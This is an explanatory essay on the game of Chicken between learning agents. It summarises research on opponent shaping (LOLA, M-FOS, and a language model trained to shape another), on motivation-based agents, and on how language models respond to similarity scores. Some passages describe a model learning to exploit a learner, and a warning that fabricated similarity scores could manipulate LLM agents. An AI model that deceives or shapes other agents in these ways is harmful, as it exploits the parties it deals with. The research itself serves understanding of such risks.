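Bully uses the opponent's payoffs but ignores how the opponent is changing. An agent that uses opponent shaping accounts for those changes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning and the behaviour that results from it. Researchers contrast a shaper with a naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment.

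An early shaping method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), assumes that the opponent is a naive learner and calculates its next learning step. A simplified version for the 7/6/2/0 game shows how this changes an agent's incentives. Let x be the probability that the agent holds out and y the probability that its opponent does. The opponent gains 1 − 3x by holding out instead of yielding, so a naive opponent with learning rate α would move from y to

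y′ = y + α(1 − 3x).

A naive learner in the agent's place would raise x whenever 1 − 3y was positive. A LOLA agent calculates its payoff at y′ instead, and includes the effect of x on y′. Its incentive to raise x is

1 − 3y′ + 3α(4 + 3x).

The last term is what the agent gains by pushing its opponent towards yielding. Suppose α is 0.1 and both agents hold out half the time. A naive learner's incentive is then −0.5, so it starts to yield more, while a LOLA agent's is 1.3, so it starts to hold out more. If the two face each other, the LOLA agent ends up always holding out and the naive learner always yielding.

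Now suppose that both agents use LOLA and already hold out all the time. Each calculates that the other is about to lower its probability of holding out to 0.8, which leaves each with an incentive of 0.7 to keep holding out, so neither backs down. *COLA* (2022), a paper on a more consistent version of the method, describes LOLA's behaviour as "arrogant" because the agents assume they can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

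### Shapers that learn from experience

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. At each step, M-FOS looks at both agents' current strategies and chooses its strategy for the next episode of the underlying game. The opponent then updates its strategy as usual. After 100 such steps, a standard learning algorithm adjusts M-FOS to increase its total payoff across all of them. M-FOS can therefore learn to accept an early loss if this leads the opponent to behave more favourably later.

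In this version of Chicken, an agent got 1 if it held out and the other yielded, 0 if both yielded, −1 if it yielded and the other held out, and −100 if both held out and clashed. The table shows the average payoffs.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 |
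| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS with a chosen starting strategy | LOLA | 0.50 | −1.50 |

Both shapers got almost the maximum payoff of 1 against a naive learner. In this game, the two agents' payoffs sum to 0 unless they clash, so the result for two LOLA agents means they clashed about 86% of the time.

The last two rows show the advantage of committing first. Lu and colleagues normally started both agents with random strategies. LOLA switched to holding out after a single update, and M-FOS did best by yielding to it. When M-FOS could also choose its starting strategy, it influenced LOLA before LOLA had committed and came out ahead.

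Two M-FOS agents almost never clashed. Lu and colleagues trained each agent against only naive learners at first and then, increasingly often, against another M-FOS agent. The average payoff doesn't show how they avoided clashes, because mutual yielding, taking turns and one-sided yielding all average 0 in this game.

Some shaping methods encourage reciprocity more directly. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one called Advantage Alignment, which can handle more than two agents and works with PPO, the algorithm used in Chicken Coop. It adds a term to PPO's update that multiplies the agent's past gains, relative to what it expected, by the opponent's current gain. An agent that has been doing better than expected gets extra credit for actions that help the opponent, while one that has been doing worse gets extra credit for actions that hurt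 the opponent.

### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the idea behind M-FOS to language models. They trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, with PPO while the copies played each other. Each copy replied with a single token, such as "S" for swerve or "G" for go straight. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and −5.

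The naive learner's prompt described the game and gave both players' last moves. The learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn from how its opponent changed between them. Its prompt also included how many times each outcome had occurred so far in the five episodes.

As a baseline, the researchers trained two naive learners together ten times. One model always ended up going straight while the other swerved, but luck decided which, and each player averaged 2.00 over the ten runs. In five runs with a shaper, the shaper averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, which pushed the opponent into swerving.

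Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information in the prompt could explain this by giving one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. That learner won in 80% of runs, but the models' initial habits already favoured it. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's actions, the initial habits favoured the opponent, and the better-informed learner lost every time. A shaper still won, with average payoffs between 2.95 and 3.00, against opponents that initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

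These results show that a language model can learn to be the hold-out, but Chicken is an easy test of shaping. The shaper ended up behaving the same way as Bully, and a program that always went straight would probably have achieved the same result. The two models earned about 4 in total with or without a shaper, so shaping only determined which one got more. The shaper's result is more impressive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where always holding out doesn't help a player against a learner. There it earned 3.96 and left its opponent with 0.10, while two naive learners earned 1 each.

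The study used only one small model, and the players could not talk to each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest that language models that keep training on their interactions could be exploited in this way, even by opponents that know nothing about how the models work. A model that has stopped training could not be shaped this way, although it might still change its behaviour in response to what it reads during a game.

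### Choosing between a hold-out and a learner

Suppose two designers each enter an agent in a long 7/6/2/0 game, and each can choose between a hold-out and a learner. If both enter hold-outs, each gets 0 a round. If only one does, the hold-out gets 7 and the learner gets 2. If both enter learners, and chance decides which one ends up holding out and which yields, each gets 4.5 on average. Since 7 > 4.5 > 2 > 0, the designers are themselves playing Chicken.

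In the mixed equilibrium, each designer enters a hold-out with probability 5/9. Both do so 31% of the time, and each designer's expected payoff is 3.11 a round. If two learners reliably yielded to each other, each would earn 6. The designers would then enter hold-outs only a third of the time, and their expected payoff would rise to 4.67. Designers therefore have less reason to enter a hold-out when learners cooperate better with each other.

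A clash between two fixed agents lasts for the whole game, because neither can back down. A designer could watch the results and replace a losing agent, but the designer would then be learning too, only more slowly than a learning agent. If one designer never replaces an agent, the other does best by giving in.

The payoffs from the experiments have the same structure.

| | Hold-out or shaper against a learner | Two learners | Learner against a hold-out or shaper | Two hold-outs or shapers |
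|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully and learners without memory | 3.38 | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| LOLA and naive learners | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.97 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS and naive learners | 0.97 | 0.00 | −1.03 | −0.01 |

The choice between Bully and a learner is a game of Chicken, and so is the choice between LOLA and a naive learner. With LOLA, a clash lowers payoffs so much that designers in the mixed equilibrium would choose LOLA only about 1% of the time.

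M-FOS may not avoid the problem. It does better than a naive learner against either type of opponent and loses almost nothing against itself, but those results come from agents with different training. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training M-FOS against naive learners commonly produces an agent that exploits them, while training two M-FOS agents together produces reciprocity. A designer who doesn't know what the opponent will be can't choose the right training in advance. If two designers each trained an M-FOS agent only against naive learners, both agents might hold out when they met.

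### Agents that perceive a different game

A designer can also change what an agent values. Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, drew on psychological research into why people pursue different goals. In their framework, each agent has a preferred level of payoff, I\*, and is less satisfied the further its actual payoff is from that level, whether above or below. If the highest payoff in the game is I_max, the agent perceives a payoff of I as

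I′ = I_max − |I − I\*|.

Merrick and Shafi call agents with a high preferred level power-motivated, those with a moderate level achievement-motivated, and those with a low level affiliation-motivated. Affiliation-motivated agents are meant to represent people who avoid competition and conflict.

Their version of Chicken has payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1. The table shows how three agents would perceive them.

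| Preferred level | T′ | R′ | S′ | P′ | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (power) | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | the opposite of what the other does |
| 3.2 (achievement) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | to yield, whatever the other does |
| 1.2 (affiliation) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | the same as what the other does |

An agent with a preferred level above 3.5 still perceives a game of Chicken. An agent with a preferred level between 1.5 and 3.5 always prefers to yield. That range covers two thirds of the full range from 1 to 4, so yielding would be the most common preference if designers chose levels at random.

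Merrick and Shafi simulated 100 pairs of agents at each of 15 preferred levels, from 3.8 down to 1.0, with both agents in a pair at the same level. The agents started with random probabilities of yielding and adjusted them over 30 games by applying the two-population replicator equations to their perceived payoffs. In power-motivated pairs, one agent became an exploiter that held out, and the other yielded. Pairs with moderate levels moved towards mutual yielding.

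Affiliation-motivated pairs moved either to mutual yielding or to a permanent clash, depending on where they started. At a preferred level of 1.2, for example, two agents that each start with less than a 37.5% chance of yielding both end up holding out. Merrick and Shafi compare this to people whose wish to avoid conflict makes them miss opportunities to cooperate. The formula suggests more simply that these agents have a preference for low payoffs rather than an aversion to conflict as such, and in Chicken a clash gives the lowest payoff.

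The psychological labels therefore need separate evidence. Merrick and Shafi cite an experiment by Terhune in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma. After a first round of mutual cooperation, both players cooperated in 46.8% of later rounds in achievement-motivated pairs, compared with 9.4% in power-motivated pairs. The result fits the framework, but it doesn't show that the same people would yield in Chicken.

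### When a yielder meets a hold-out

Merrick and Shafi also simulated 100 pairs of agents with different preferred levels, 3.9 for one agent and 1.1 for the other. They report that the agent with the higher level tended to become the exploiter and the other to yield.

Their formula doesn't support a stable split of this kind. The agent with the low level perceives a clash as worth 3.9 and yielding to a hold-out as worth 3.1, so it would rather clash. Once it starts holding out, the other agent does better by yielding, and then the agent with the low level prefers to yield as well. The two should therefore keep changing their behaviour. Over a full cycle, the agent with the high level would hold out about 56% of the time and the other about 44%, only a slight tendency in the direction Merrick and Shafi report.

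An agent with a moderate level is a clearer example, because it yields no matter what its opponent does. Against a power-motivated agent or Bully, it would get 2 every round and its opponent would get 4. It would have no reason to change, since it perceives resisting as worse than being exploited.

The next table compares three types of agent in a long 7/6/2/0 game, using the actual payoffs. It assumes that when two learners play each other, one ends up holding out and the other yielding, by chance.

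| Agent | Against a yielder | Against a learner | Against a hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Learns | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Always holds out | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Two yielders do better together than any other pair, with a total of 12 a round. But a designer who cares only about the actual payoff has no reason to enter a yielder, because a learner does at least as well against every opponent. Even a naive learner that isn't built to exploit other agents will learn to hold out against a yielder, because doing so gets it 7. If designers can choose only between a yielder and a hold-out, they are playing the original game themselves.

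Changing what agents value can therefore reliably prevent clashes only if someone controls all the agents, or at least one in every pair. If they control only one in each pair, the agents that yield may bear the whole burden.

An agent that mostly yields can protect itself by occasionally resisting, as the forgiving version of tit-for-tat does. If it holds out in response to a quarter of its opponent's hold-outs, an opponent that always holds out earns 5.25 a round, less than the 6 it could get by yielding. An opponent that learns from long experience therefore has a reason to stop. If the opponent never learns, the agent earns 1.5 a round instead of the 2 it would get by always yielding, and the two clash in a quarter of rounds.

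## Language models told how alike they are

A designer who controls only one agent in a pair cannot make the other yield. But if both agents run on the same language model, or on models trained on largely the same text, they may well make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether models use this similarity when choosing how to act. They told each model how similar its opponent was, on a scale from 0 to 100%, then had it choose an action in a game played only once.

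### Chicken with a similarity score

Five models played Chicken: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. The payoffs were T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10. In the prompt, the researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They then gave it a similarity score, which they described as a measure of how similarly the two agents reason about the same strategic problem, and said the other agent could see the score too. Each model reasoned in writing and then stated a probability for each action, so it could answer with a mixed strategy. The researchers collected ten answers for each decision.

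When the prompt didn't mention similarity, most models yielded about 90% of the time. This matches the mixed equilibrium, where the probability of not yielding is (T − R)/(T − R + S − P), or 1/10 with these payoffs. When the prompt gave a similarity score, the models usually yielded with certainty, but Claude Haiku 4.5 yielded only 70% to 90% of the time at scores below 80%. At a score of zero, Gemini 3 Flash yielded 70% of the time and Gemma 4 31B never did.

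The models had little to gain from the score. The two payoffs add up to zero unless the players clash, so the players' average payoff is −10 times the probability of a clash. Two players that each yield 90% of the time clash in 1% of games and average −0.1, compared with 0 if both always yield.

A score of zero could do much more harm. Kundu and colleagues point out that an agent might go straight because it expects a completely different opponent not to do the same. But a score of zero may only mean that the two choices are unrelated, not that they will be opposite. The opponent also sees the same score, so if it is another copy of Gemma 4 31B, it will go straight too, and both will lose 10.

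### Games in which cooperation was harder to induce

All nine models in the study played a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The table shows the results as the score rose from 0 to 100%.

| Model | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | switched abruptly from never to always, by a score of 60% to 80% |
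| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | rose from never to always over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | rose from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | chose both actions often at every score, and cooperated slightly more as it rose |

A low score therefore had little effect on most models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it usually made them yield every time.

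The models that responded also took the payoffs into account. When the researchers made a partner's cooperation worth 3 or 7 points more, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as one would expect of agents that compare average payoffs.

The wording also affected some models' choices. When the prompt stated how different the two agents were instead of how similar, Gemma 4 31B cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always held out.

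Cooperation was hardest to induce in a public goods game with three players. Each player could keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally. Gemini 3 Flash contributed at high rates once the score reached 60%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't contribute at all.

Kundu and colleagues suggest that the number of players caused the difficulty. If each of the other two has a 50% chance of making the same choice, the chance that both do is only 25%. But a contributor breaks even if just one of them also contributes. Each unit in the pool returns half a unit to every player, so a contributor loses half a unit and gains half a unit for each other player who contributes. With two others, contributing raises a player's expected payoff if the score is above 50%, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.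 The payoffs alone therefore don't explain why the models cooperated less.

### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues developed the concept of a similarity equilibrium to describe this kind of reasoning. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers changing it. That player assumes the other will make the same change with probability b, their similarity, and otherwise keep the original strategy. The strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, under this assumption, no change would increase the player's expected payoff.

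When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When b is 1, it is the best strategy that two exact copies could share. For the 7/6/2/0 game, the strategy can also be calculated for values of b between 0 and 1.

Suppose both players yield and one considers holding out with a small probability ε. If the other makes the same change, it also holds out with probability ε, but each player draws its action separately. The expected gain from the change is

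ε(1 − 4b) − 3bε².

The 1 is the gain from holding out against a player who yields (7 instead of 6). The 4 is the loss from yielding when the other player holds out (2 instead of 6). The last term is the extra loss if both hold out. If b is at least 1/4, no value of ε brings a gain, so mutual yielding is stable.

If players could only switch completely from yielding to holding out, ε would be 1 and the gain would be 1 − 7b. Mutual yielding would then be stable at similarities of 1/7 or more. Between 1/7 and 1/4, a player gains by holding out occasionally but not by holding out every time, because two players that rarely hold out will hardly ever clash.

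Below a similarity of 1/4, each player in equilibrium holds out with probability (1 − 4b)/(3(1 + b)).

| Similarity | Each player holds out | Clashes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 4.67 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% | 5.36 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.3% | 5.82 |
| 0.25 or more | never | none | 6 |

The limit of 1/4 equals (T − R)/(R − S), which is also the lowest chance of another round at which tit-for-tat deters a single hold-out. In both cases a player gains T − R by holding out and risks losing R − S if the other player also holds out. A tit-for-tat player copies the hold-out a round later, while a similar agent may make the same choice in the same round.

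In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is stable only if similarity is at least 2/3, or 1/2 if players can only switch completely. These minimums are higher than in the 7/6/2/0 game of Chicken because of the payoffs, not the type of game. Swapping the last two payoffs of that Chicken game gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with a minimum of 1/5, slightly lower than in Chicken. In the version of Chicken that the models played, T − R and R − S are both 1, so mutual yielding is stable only between exact copies. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a similarity of 1/2 is enough for mutual cooperation.

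The two games differ more clearly at low similarity. In the models' Prisoner's Dilemma, holding out every time is the only equilibrium until similarity reaches 1/2. In Chicken, players yield most of the time even when similarity is zero, and slight similarity leads them to yield more.

### Why a low score was enough in Chicken

Most models stopped holding out altogether, which is a larger effect than the equilibrium predicts. In equilibrium, each player in the models' version of Chicken would still hold out 8% of the time at a score of 10% and 3% of the time at a score of 50%.

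The likely reason is how the models expected an opponent to play when it didn't match their choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some treated the score as the probability that the opponent would choose the same action, and usually assumed that it would otherwise play the strategy that is rational for an independent player. In Chicken that strategy is the mixed equilibrium, against which yielding and holding out earn the same. Only the chance of a match can then make one action better, and it favours yielding because a model earns much more when both yield than when both hold out.

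With the 7/6/2/0 payoffs and a score of 10%, for example, the sum is as follows:

- Yielding earns 6 if the opponent matches and 4.67 on average if it doesn't, or 4.8 overall.
- Holding out earns 0 if the opponent matches and 4.67 on average if it doesn't, or 4.2 overall.

Yielding has the higher expected payoff at any score above zero, so a model that reasons this way will yield every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a model assumes that an opponent that doesn't match will hold out. Cooperating then earns 2 with a probability equal to the score, while holding out earns 1 for certain, so cooperating is the better choice only when the score is above 50%. This would explain why a low score had so much more effect in Chicken, although the researchers' published examples of the models' reasoning come from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

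The argument has a flaw. If all agents reason this way, even an opponent that isn't designed to match will yield. Holding out would then gain 1 against such an opponent and lose 10 in a match, so it is better on average only if the score is below 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers raised the score in steps of ten percentage points, so a model that compared only the two pure actions would still have yielded at every score above zero.

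### Whether an agent's own choice is evidence

All these calculations assume that an agent may treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Evidential decision theory allows this, but causal decision theory does not, because neither agent's choice affects the other's. The two theories can therefore recommend different actions for the same degree of similarity between the agents.

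Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, argue that players in a symmetric game should expect each other to arrive at the same strategy, because each knows that the other is equally rational and faces the same situation. They conclude that each player should choose the strategy that is best if both follow it. The result is the same as a similarity equilibrium with b equal to 1.

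In Chicken, this means that both players always yield if 2R is at least T + S, as in the 7/6/2/0 game. In the 7/4/2/0 game, each player should yield 90% of the time. By chance, sometimes only one of them then yields, and they average 4.05 each, compared with 4 if both always yielded. Taking turns would be best, with an average of 4.5, but two players with identical strategies can't arrange that in a single round without a shared signal.

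The economist Ken Binmore objected that earlier arguments of this kind work only because they exclude every outcome in which the players act differently, which turns two separate decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players can use mixed strategies and so may act differently.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a player still can't consider using a different strategy from the other player's. In the 7/6/2/0 game, a player who expects the other to yield would earn 7 by holding out. Equal rationality doesn't settle the question either. Two causal reasoners would also reach the same conclusion, but in Chicken that conclusion would be the mixed equilibrium.

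The language models disagreed in much the same way. At a score of 80% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in one answer that both players would see that holding out was always better, so both would hold out. In another answer it cooperated, because it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 on average and holding out 1.4. GPT-5.4 mini held out even at 100%, arguing that two players who reason alike would both hold out.

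Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons in these answers. Nearly all of them involved the model's own payoff, and few involved the players' combined payoff. Arguments from symmetry became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers. The main reason models cooperated therefore seems to have been the expected gain in their own payoff.

Chicken is a weaker test than the Prisoner's Dilemma of which decision theory a model follows. A causal reasoner always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the mixed equilibrium of the models' Chicken game it yields 90% of the time anyway. GPT-5.4 mini ignored the similarity score in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the researchers don't list it among the exceptions in Chicken.

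Kundu and colleagues present their equilibrium as a description of how models behave, and doubt that they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would follow it. They also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, similarity scores may influence future models more than current ones.

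### Scores that contain no information

Even on the evidential view, a score should matter only if it helps predict how the other agent will choose. To test this, the researchers told models which benchmark the score came from and asked them to think hard about how important that benchmark was for their decision. In two control conditions, an outside process flipped a coin or rolled a die for each agent, ignoring the agent's own answers, and the score measured how often the two random sequences matched.

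Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when this meaningless score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, but cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

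The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four benchmarks. The models agreed on most questions about morals, personality and decision theory, but much less often on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. They earned an average of 1.73 with scores from the moral questions and 1.02 with scores from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model would earn 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. The same models could therefore cooperate or not depending on which benchmark the scores came from.

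Most of this difference disappeared when the models judged similarity for themselves from another model's answers and explanations. This happened only because they rated the other model as highly similar on every benchmark, including Humanity's Last Exam, where the average payoff rose to 1.62.

Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate agents. In the 7/6/2/0 game, an agent that convinced its opponent that they were alike and then held out would earn 7 straight away, whereas Bully, the fixed hold-out described earlier, had to clash repeatedly with a learner before the learner gave way. The deceived agent would get 2, the most it could get against an opponent that holds out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would get the worst payoff and could have done better by holding out. Believing a false score therefore does an agent less harm in Chicken than in the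 Prisoner's Dilemma, but the deceiver benefits in both games.

### Repeated games

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn about each other from their actions, without relying on a score. An early test suggested that language models made poor use of this information. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not take turns with its partner in Battle of the Sexes until they prompted it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

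*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models in 38 games, including Chicken and a version with a lower payoff for a clash. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds and the full history of play. Sixteen of the models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition.

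Affonso measured risk-taking by how often a model went straight in Chicken, and 20 of the 25 models did so less than 9% of the time. Strict turn-taking requires a player to go straight in half of the rounds, so these models can't have taken turns in more than 18% of their games. Taking turns may not have improved their payoffs, since it beats mutual yielding only in some versions of Chicken.

The models differed far more in ten other games, most of them Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. There, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso suggests that the models take few risks because training penalises extreme outputs. A simpler explanation is that yielding in Chicken guarantees that a player avoids the worst payoff, whereas cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma risks it.

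Models that yield this readily will seldom clash with each other, but an agent that always holds out can exploit them, like the yielders described earlier. Newer versions may also behave differently. Cooperation in the ten other games fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. A designer who relies on a model to yield would therefore need to test each new version against both copies of itself and opponents that hold out.
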